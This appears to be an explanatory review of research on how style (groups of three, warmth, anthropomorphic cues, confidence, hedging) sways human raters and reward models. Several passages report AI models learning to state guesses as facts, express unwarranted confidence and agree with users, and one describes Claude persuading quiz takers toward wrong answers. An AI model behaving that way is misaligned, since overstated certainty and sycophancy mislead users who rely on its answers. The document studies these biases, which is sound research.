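Language models use figures of speech in a recognisable pattern. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 225 argumentative texts in English: 75 by expert writers, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human texts came from magazines and websites and predated ChatGPT. Bakhshi asked the models to write on the experts' topics.

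| Average number per text | Experts | Non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three parallel words or phrases | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

The models' texts were slightly longer, but that explains only a small part of the difference, because the models still used 6.8 groups of three per 100 sentences, compared with the experts' 4.0. The models also spread their devices more evenly through a text, while the experts tended to cluster them. Bakhshi suggests that experts save such devices for the points where the argument needs them.

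Bakhshi did not count metaphors. The counts of other devices are less certain than they look, because a language model made them and Bakhshi did not systematically check them against human judgments. The prompt told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and be honest about uncertainty, which could also have affected their style. Bakhshi accepts that it may have discouraged rhetorical questions.

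Models may write in threes because raters liked it, but the habit could also come from speeches and advertising copy in the pretraining data, or from examples that developers wrote for the model to imitate. To show that raters were responsible, a researcher would need to count how often one model uses the device before and after training on preference data, and then check whether raters choose answers that contain it. The shortage of rhetorical questions may likewise be due to raters disliking them, or to answers having less need for them.

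### What changes people's minds, and what changes a model's?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares people and language models as readers. The study uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The researchers asked eight language models to play the poster and judge each reply separately.

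The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues estimated how features of a reply related to its success with each group. In the table below, a number above 1 means replies with more of a feature succeeded more often, and a number below 1 means they succeeded less often.

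| Feature of the reply | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

These numbers are odds ratios. The ratio of 1.07 for definitive wording turns an even chance into 52%, and the ratio of 1.46 for length turns it into 59%, so definitive wording mattered far less than length. But longer replies may also contain better arguments, and people who know a subject may write about it more definitively. Chen and colleagues did not rewrite any replies, so their results cannot separate wording from content as a counterfactual pair would.

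The clearest difference between people and models is that replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post did better with people and worse with models. Chen and colleagues also describe the models as more responsive to formatting, but the evidence for that is thin. The estimate for people is slightly higher than for models and only just misses statistical significance. The models also supplied eight times as many judgments, which makes small effects easier to detect.

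Purely emotional appeals changed people's minds 42% of the time and the models' 24% of the time. This comparison rests on only about 60 replies, because nearly all the others also used reasoning or appealed to the writer's credibility. The models' judgments also depended heavily on their instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight models became harder to persuade. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge would therefore get somewhat different preferences, and those preferences could change with the prompt.

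### From persuasion to ratings

None of these experiments asked raters to choose between a metaphorical and a literal version of an AI answer, or gave such a pair to a reward model. Chen and colleagues did not include metaphor among their features. Metaphor could affect ratings more than attitudes, as in the experiments where vivid messages only seemed more persuasive. It could also affect ratings less, because a rater who sees both versions side by side may notice that the metaphor adds nothing, whereas participants in persuasion experiments usually read only one.

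If raters chose the metaphorical version 54% of the time, in line with Sopory and Dillard's average, metaphor would add about 0.16 to the reward, slightly less than the 0.20 in the earlier jargon example. Detecting such a preference reliably would take more than a thousand comparisons.

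## Does sounding human win trust and higher ratings?

Anthropomorphic language is wording that presents a system as human-like, such as "I feel" or "Happy to help!" People judging a single chatbot tend to trust it slightly more when it is friendly, though its apparent competence matters far more. When people choose between two written answers, they tend, if anything, to pick the one that sounds less human.

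### Which cues make a system sound human?

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, list 14 ways a chatbot's text can seem human. Some concern how the chatbot presents itself: using the word "I" and claiming to have a body, a life history or feelings. Others concern how it treats the user, such as expressing empathy or validating what the user has written. A spoken voice also makes a system seem more human, but the list covers only text.

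Ibrahim and colleagues looked for these 14 behaviours in 4,800 messages from each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. First-person pronouns and validation were the only two that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. For nine of the 14, at least half of first appearances came after the chatbot's opening reply, so preference data that compare only opening replies would miss many of them.

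Used together, the cues do make a chatbot seem more human. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people chat with a version of Google's Gemini. Those whose version used many of the cues rated it 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, while those whose version used few rated it 3.25. The researchers did not ask whether people trusted the more human-like version or preferred its answers.

Some of these cues also make factual claims. "Happy to help!" is a rhetorical device because it leaves the content of an answer unchanged, but "I loved climbing trees as a child" is false when a language model writes it, so a rater who marks it down is checking facts. A later section covers how reward models score such claims, including a claim to learn continuously.

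A separate kind of anthropomorphic language is the use of human terms to describe AI, such as writing that a model "thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on 815 people, most of whom read articles about AI with or without such terms. On 12 of 13 measures of opinion, such as whether AI will replace doctors, the evidence favoured no effect, and on the other it was inconclusive. A text about the dangers of AI did change some opinions, so the method could detect a shift. The experiment did not test how raters respond to a chatbot that calls itself "I".

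### The word "I" and a spoken voice

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 US adults asked a simulated language model 20 preset questions, including ones about the usual dose of a drug and the safe temperature for cooked chicken. Every participant got the same answers, except that they opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

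The voice made answers seem slightly more accurate. An answer with a 50% chance of earning at least a given accuracy rating as text would have had about a 55% chance with the voice added. Cohn and colleagues report a standard error of 0.004 for this effect, which looks too small, because the differences between participants alone imply about 0.034. Even at 0.034, the effect is about three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. The voice did not change how trustworthy participants found the system overall, or how likely they were to check its answers elsewhere.

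The word "I" had no overall effect on perceived accuracy, human-likeness or trust. It raised perceived accuracy only for answers about medication, and lowered it for answers about careers. Both effects were tiny, turning a 50% chance into roughly 52.5% and 48% respectively. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs but made career advice sound like an opinion. They also note that participants may have stopped noticing a phrase that opened every answer, so the experiment is a weak test of a chatbot that uses "I" throughout.

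Participants who found the system more human-like trusted it more. Part of that link comes from how human-likeness was measured, because one of the five questions in the score was about the system's competence.

A follow-up, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the same two cues, speech and "I", on 1,530 US adults from four generations. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than older people did. But speech raised perceived accuracy, with no sign that the effect differed between generations, and "I" again had no general effect. If raters behave the same way, younger ones may score every answer lower. That would not affect a reward model, which learns only from differences between answers.

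### Warmth, competence and empathy

Warmth and empathy usually run through a whole reply, so they may influence readers more than a single pronoun does. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested both qualities on 115 people with an average age of 21. Each person had 18 interactions with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0, about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships.

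Prompts set the chatbot's manner at one of three levels, from minimal to maximal. The prompts varied warmth and competence for 58 participants. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7 after every two interactions. The table shows how much the average rating rose from the lowest level to the highest.

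| What the prompts increased | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Competence | not significant | 2.31 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | not significant | not significant | 0.27 |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human and closer to the user, but no more trustworthy.

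Raising warmth from minimal to medium accounted for 0.54 of the 0.60 rise in trust, and the further rise at maximal warmth was not significant. Commercial chatbots are usually friendly already, so making them friendlier might increase trust only a little.

The prompts probably changed more than tone. Their definition of warmth included trustworthiness and sincerity, and participants rated the warmest versions 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. A chatbot told to show minimal competence may also have given worse answers, which would explain part of the large effect of competence. Training a model to be warm, instead of prompting it, can also affect its accuracy, as a later section explains.

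In the warmth and competence group, participants who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot 4.09 for human-likeness, compared with 3.32 among those who discussed biology or history. They also felt closer to it, but ratings of trust and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of topic.

### Believing in a mind and taking its advice

People who find a chatbot human-like may think it is intelligent, has feelings, or both. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined which of these beliefs are associated with following its advice. They asked 410 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, such as planning and happiness, and how conscious it was. The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each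 answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

The advice really came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When it contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. Among people who thought it had almost no feelings, those who rated its intelligence 20 points higher on a 100-point scale switched about 6 percentage points more often. People who thought it had more feelings switched slightly less often.

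Believing that ChatGPT was conscious had a correlation of −0.10 with taking its advice, and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Rating a chatbot is closer to reporting trust than to taking advice, so seeming conscious might help a chatbot's ratings even if it doesn't make people take its advice.

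Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs and did not vary the chatbot's wording, so something else could explain the correlations. For instance, people who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious and also took less of its advice. The questions were also factual, and a capacity for feelings might matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship.

### Scoring how human a text sounds

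To find out from existing preference data whether people prefer human-sounding answers, researchers must score hundreds of thousands of texts for how human they sound. Counting the word "I" would miss most of what makes a text sound human. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) propose a score called HumT, which uses a language model to estimate who would be likely to say something. For example, "Hello!" is more likely to follow "She said" than "It said", while a line of computer code is more likely to follow "It said".

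HumT compares the probabilities that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives to the text with each opening:

HumT(text) = ln( [P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)] / P("It said" + text) )

If the two human versions together are three times as probable as the "It said" version, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they are half as probable, the score is about −0.7. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so the opening of an answer strongly affects its score.

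Four students familiar with the project labelled samples of model answers and web pages as human-like or not, and the texts they called human-like had higher HumT scores on average. Scores tend to be higher for texts with pronouns, especially "I", and warm words, and lower for longer texts and those with long words and sentences. Cheng and colleagues built a similar score for warmth, which compares openings such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said". Its correlation with HumT in model answers was only 0.45, so a preference for low HumT is not simply a preference for cold answers.

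### Which answers do people choose?

Cheng and colleagues compared the HumT scores of winning and losing answers to the same prompts in five preference datasets. In all five, the winning answers sounded less human on average. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human and asked people to compare its answers with the original model's on prompts from three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Who made the original choices | Human-likeness of winning answers | Less human-like model against original |
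|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 1,500 people in 75 countries | 4% lower, the largest gap | 44% to 35% |
| LMSys | Visitors to a chatbot comparison site | Lower in all ten topics, though not significantly for maths | 40% to 35% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | Lower | 38% to 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters | Lower | not tested |
| SHP | Reddit users, through their votes | Lower | not tested |

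The 4% is a difference in average scores, not in how often people chose the less human-like answer. In PRISM, the average HumT score was about 0.04 for winning answers and 0.08 for losing ones (the paper's text appears to swap the two numbers). Since HumT is a logarithm, a gap of 0.04 means the ratio of human to non-human probability was about 4% lower for the winners. UltraFeedback is weaker evidence than the other datasets about what people like, because a language model made its choices.

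The answers in these datasets differed in more than tone. When a user asked how to make code run asynchronously, "No problem, I can help you with that!" lost to an answer that listed several ways to do it. When a user asked a model its age, an answer that gave it as 30 lost to one that explained that the model was an AI. The losing answers sounded more human, but the first was unhelpful and the second was false. Length may matter too, since longer texts tend to have lower HumT scores and, as noted earlier, longer answers tend to win.

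The comparison with Llama 3 is more direct. The less human-like version won on 40% of 500 prompts and the original won on 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the prompts that had a winner, the less human-like version won 53%. Even this small lead may not be due to tone, because Cheng and colleagues trained the new version on 500 pairs in which the winning answer sounded less human, so it could have learned other qualities of winning answers too. They also trained a control model on randomly chosen pairs, but did not include it in the comparison.

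Among raters who explained their choices, those who preferred the original called it "friendly" and "engaging", while others found the new version "less wordy" and "more to the point". One objected to an AI apologising to a bereaved family on the grounds that AI does not feel things. Sounding human can therefore win or lose a comparison depending on the rater. In PRISM, age, gender, race and experience with language models did not explain which version raters preferred.

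### How can warmth raise trust and still lose?

A person rating one chatbot has no other answer to compare it with, but a rater given two answers to the same question can see that one opens with "What a great question!" and the other with the reason the sky is blue. If the first seems less informative, its friendliness may not make up for that. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, moving from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, over three times as much as moving across the whole range of warmth did.

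The baseline also matters. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth helped mainly when the alternative was a cold chatbot, whereas the Llama 3 model in the other study already opened many answers with pleasantries. People may like some warmth but dislike more of it. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this when they prompted a model to sound less human instead of training it to. Its answers often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic", and people liked them less.

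Preferences also vary by topic. The gap was largest in PRISM, which contains many questions about contested values, where users may not want a machine to offer personal opinions. For greetings, winning answers were instead 3% more human-like, although this difference was not significant. A rater who prefers "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query" is not showing a bias, because it is a better reply to a greeting.

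A reward model that can distinguish between these prompts might learn to favour a friendly tone in greetings and a plainer one in answers about politics. If it learns only an average, the mix of prompts in its training data will determine which tone it favours. Benchmarks can also favour one style over another. In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the preferred answers in the chat category are more human-like than the rejected ones, and that category makes up a quarter of the overall score. In one of the benchmark's sets of maths problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a reward model could score well there by penalising the word "I".

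## Do confident or technical answers hide their errors?

Raters seem to miss more errors in confident answers. The evidence on technical answers is weaker and more mixed. An assertive answer to "How long should I boil an egg?" might be "Seven minutes", while a hedged answer might be "Perhaps around seven minutes, but I'm not sure". Hedges can be padding, but they can also help a reader judge how far to trust an answer. If raters mark them down either way, a model trained on their choices may learn not to express uncertainty.

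### An experiment with hidden instructions

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts contained only the task, while others added one of four instructions that the raters never saw. Two instructions changed assertiveness, telling the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The other two changed complexity, asking for either long words and technical terms, as if from an expert, or short words, as if for a child.

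This produced 1,500 answers. One group of raters scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, a second looked for seven kinds of error, and a third scored how assertive and complex each answer was. Using separate groups matters because Hosking and colleagues found that people's quality scores followed errors more closely when they had just checked for errors themselves.

Hosking and colleagues told the error-checkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical checker spent less than three minutes on a pair. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate how many errors the answers really contained.

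### Which errors did raters miss?

The table shows how many answers contained a factual error according to each group.

| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers. Raters reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive answers, more than half as many in cautious answers, and about a fifth as many in answers written with no hidden instruction. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request, for example by getting a detail of the news article wrong. Raters found this in 2.6% of assertive answers, and the researchers in 19.3%.

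Complexity had no comparable effect on how well raters caught factual errors. They reported about a quarter as many errors as the researchers did in complex answers and about a fifth as many in simple ones, so this experiment gives no sign that technical wording hid false claims. Technical wording may have hidden repetition, though, since raters noticed it in 3.2% of complex answers and the researchers noticed it in 15.2%.

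Raters also overlooked repetition in assertive answers. A confident tone has no obvious connection with repetition, so this looks like the halo effect described earlier, in which a good overall impression influences more specific judgments. Another test supports this explanation. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, the raters reported more factual errors in it, although being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less factual.

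The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they come from small samples. The researchers found 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones, 11 in 59 complex ones and 15 in 60 simple ones. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that assertive answers contain more errors or that complex answers contain fewer. The raters' figures come from roughly 300 answers of each version before exclusions. Raters reported three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found no evidence that the cautious answers contained more.

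The researchers were also imperfect judges. They had written the hidden instructions, so they could probably tell from the tone which instruction had produced an answer, and they may have looked harder for mistakes where they expected them. The table also leaves out refusals, which made up 24% of responses under the cautious instruction and 3.5% with no instruction. If the models refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious answers dealt with easier ones. All five models date from 2023. Current models probably make fewer and subtler errors, and raters might miss a different share of them.

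### Do raters reward confidence itself?

Quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, because a good answer may also seem more confident. The effects of the hidden instructions are more informative. Asking for assertive or complex writing raised quality scores only slightly, while asking for caution produced the lowest scores.

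But the cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater would be right to give that answer a low score. Since the answers differ in more than assertiveness, some of the link between assertiveness and rated quality reflects real differences in quality.

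Factual errors, by contrast, had little effect on quality scores. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 other answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated that, of all the kinds of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Different people scored quality and checked for errors, so the scorers may have missed the false claims, or noticed them and not minded much. Either way, a reward model trained on their scores would reward accuracy only weakly.

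Training on human feedback may also make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models did at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models also differed in other ways.

### Why can technical wording help and hurt?

The slightly higher scores for complex answers seem to conflict with Oppenheimer's finding that long words make an author seem less intelligent. Technical wording can suggest that the writer knows the subject, but it can also make the text harder to read, which readers may hold against the writer. Which effect is stronger depends on what the technical words add and on who is reading.

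Oppenheimer mostly swapped words for longer or shorter synonyms, so his readers had to work harder but learned nothing more. A model told to write like an expert can also add detail and more precise terms, as in the technical sentence about exercise in the first section. The plain answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues may also have been at a disadvantage, because adults may not like being addressed as children. Raters also tended to see complex answers as more assertive, so part of the 0.53 correlation could be due to confidence.

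How difficult the text is to begin with probably matters too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared chat messages from people and language models trying to persuade someone. A standard formula based on word and sentence length placed the people's messages at a US third- or fourth-grade reading level and those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at an eighth-grade level. Most adults can easily read eighth-grade prose, so Claude's messages may have sounded more expert without requiring much more effort to read. The sociology abstract that Oppenheimer simplified was already difficult, and making it even harder would have strained readers more.

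Liu and colleagues suggest that complex language made the models seem more expert, but they did not test whether messages with a higher reading level persuaded more people. Experts may find jargon easier to read, but Hosking and colleagues did not compare raters who knew a subject with raters who didn't.

### Does hedging make a message less convincing?

In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, 708 US adults each answered ten two-choice quiz questions while chatting with a persuader, which was either another person or Claude. The researchers told the persuader which answer to argue for, and about half the time it was the wrong one. The human persuaders competed for £10 bonuses.

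Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy to 55%, from 70% among people who took the quiz alone.

People hedged about 40% more often than language models did, using words such as "maybe" and "probably". Persuaders who hedged more were no less successful, so hedging does not seem to explain why people persuaded less. Words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", predicted success. Claude used them more than people did, which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of the 7.6-percentage-point gap between Claude and the human persuaders.

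That leaves most of the gap unexplained, and even the 1.5 points may not be due to those words. The persuaders chose their own wording, so messages with "absolutely" in them may have differed in other ways too. The result on hedging is also uncertain, because the researchers' list of hedges included "about", "around" and "would", which often express no doubt. Counting such words could hide a real effect, so although the study found no evidence that hedging weakens a message, it does not rule this out.

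In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt and certainty. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of winning texts and 5.0% of losing ones, while expressions of certainty appeared in 2.7% of winning texts and 3.0% of losing ones. Raters seemed to prefer plain statements to both. The differences are small, and some of the dislike of hedges may be deserved, since hedged texts could also be less accurate or less complete.

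Plain statements may do well because people already read them as confident. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time both when the reply began with an expression of certainty and when it simply began to answer. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

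Confidence can backfire when people catch a mistake. In the study by Liu and colleagues, some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Raters of AI answers usually have less chance to learn this way, because nobody tells them later which of their preferred answers were wrong.

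### How do reward models score a hedge?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models penalise hedging. They first set out how an ideal reward model that could tell right from wrong answers would score them:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Hedging should not raise the score of a correct answer, because it makes the reader doubt something true, or lower the score of a wrong answer, because it warns the reader. Any correct answer should score at least as well as any wrong one, however the two are worded.

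The researchers tested five reward models on four sets of questions, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and academic subjects. Four of the models were close to the best available, and the fifth, DeBERTa, was older. Direct answers began "The answer is", and hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In the table below, the middle column gives the range across the four sets. The last column shows how much less often a reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one when only the correct answer was hedged.

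| Reward model | Preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

Overall, all five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception within any one question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on a general-knowledge set. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it had little room to fall because it was right only about half the time even without hedges.

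Counting wins can exaggerate a reward model's bias, but the loss of accuracy shows that the penalty for hedging was often large enough to outweigh the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on mathematics questions.

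The reward model also penalized the phrase almost regardless of whether it had identified the right answer. On the academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect a policy. Suppose the policy's answer is right with probability p. Hedging lowers the reward by a when the answer is right and raises it by b when the answer is wrong. On average, hedging then pays when

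(1 − p) × b > p × a

If a and b are equal, the policy gets a higher expected reward by hedging whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. In most of these tests, however, hedging lowered the reward for wrong answers too, so b is negative and hedging never raises the expected reward, however unlikely the answer is to be right. A policy trained hard on such a reward would tend to state its guesses as facts, unless something else in the reward favoured hedging.

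Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, on short factual answers. A more informative hedge, such as "this depends on your kidney function", might score better. They also did not show the pairs to people, so we can't tell from the test whether the reward models inherited the preference from raters or amplified it. A later section describes their method for reducing the penalty.

Zhou and colleagues tested the same DeBERTa reward model and datasets used to train it, which allows a rough comparison with raters. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86, the same order of preference as in the data. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges means a 99.7% chance that the plain statement wins, a far stronger preference than the slight one in the datasets. But Zhou and colleagues scored opening phrases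 such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. On the complete wrong answers used by Fein and colleagues, DeBERTa scored the hedged version higher about a third of the time, so the scores for fragments probably exaggerate how much it penalizes hedging.

### What if the answer states its confidence?

A model can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, in which one answer is known to be better. They made two copies of each answer, then added a final line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 on one copy and 0 to 3 on the other. Both reward models in their main test consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the researchers gave the worse answer high confidence and the better one low confidence, the reward models chose the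 worse answer much more often than before.

Some reward models favour particular numbers, so Fein and colleagues expressed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". They checked whether reward models preferred higher stated confidence on questions where the models could pick out the correct answer. The correlation was between 0.00 and 0.35 for the five models, where 1 would mean a perfect match, so some models linked stated confidence to correctness, but none strongly.

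Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the trained models nearly always reported high confidence, while the earlier versions reported a wider range. This fits the bias in the reward models but doesn't prove that the bias caused it. Some of the extra confidence was justified. In one of their own training runs, Llama 3's accuracy on these questions rose from 72% to 76%, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy shrank from 0.21 to 0.17.

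Raters probably did not teach reward models this preference directly. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack answers that state a confidence score, so raters had few chances to choose between a score of 9 and a score of 2. The reward models may have generalised from raters' preference for direct wording, or they may have inherited the preference for high scores from the language models they were built on.

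## How do these preferences get into reward models?

The preference for high confidence scores suggests that raters are not the only source of a reward model's preferences. A reward model can come to favor a rhetorical device because raters like it, or because it tends to occur in answers that win for other reasons. The preference can also come from the base model, or from AI-written answers and labels in the training data. The source matters because more careful raters might correct a preference of their own but can do little about one that the base model already had.

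### What raters reward

To find out which features raters reward, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paid raters' choices. GPT-4 read each pair and reported which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, empathetic, authoritative or in agreement with the user. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

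P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are about equal. Each α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference split into 23 parts.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that wins 56% of the time has a bonus of about 0.24, close to the 0.20 in the earlier jargon example. But bonuses add up, so an answer ahead on four such features would win about 72% of the time.

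Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features. Sharma and colleagues ran checks that left out part of the data or one of the features, and in some of these authoritativeness ranked above agreement. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The 6-point limit also applies to empathy, friendliness and politeness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly reports that winning answers were slightly more positive in tone, but that sentiment and politeness each had little influence.

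The 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The features therefore capture much of what a reward model could learn from these raters, though some, such as relevance, concern substance rather than style.

The weights for individual features are less certain. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and its instructions described authoritative answers as confident or forceful and possibly lacking nuance. Length was not one of the features, so if authoritative answers also tended to be longer, some of their advantage may be due to length.

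Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, but Sharma and colleagues' regression did not account for this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Their data came from HH-RLHF, the more recent Community Alignment dataset, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

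| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less | Winner agreed more, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three datasets, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and it lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, which may make disagreement less welcome. How much raters prefer agreement depends a good deal on who they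 are and what the researchers ask them to do.

Raters also seem to like familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which annotators tended to favour answers that a base model found more probable, even when the answers were equally correct. Since common phrasing is probable and easy to read, this comes fairly close to measuring processing fluency in preference data. A reward model could therefore favour conventional answers even if it copied raters perfectly.

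### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena uses votes to rank language models. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one strength score for each model, so a model that wins by writing longer answers looks stronger than it otherwise would. In 2024 the site introduced style control, which adds terms for length and formatting:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists)

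Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers. Each style term is a standardised difference between the answers, such as how much longer A is than B. The fit estimates the strengths and the style weights (γ) together.

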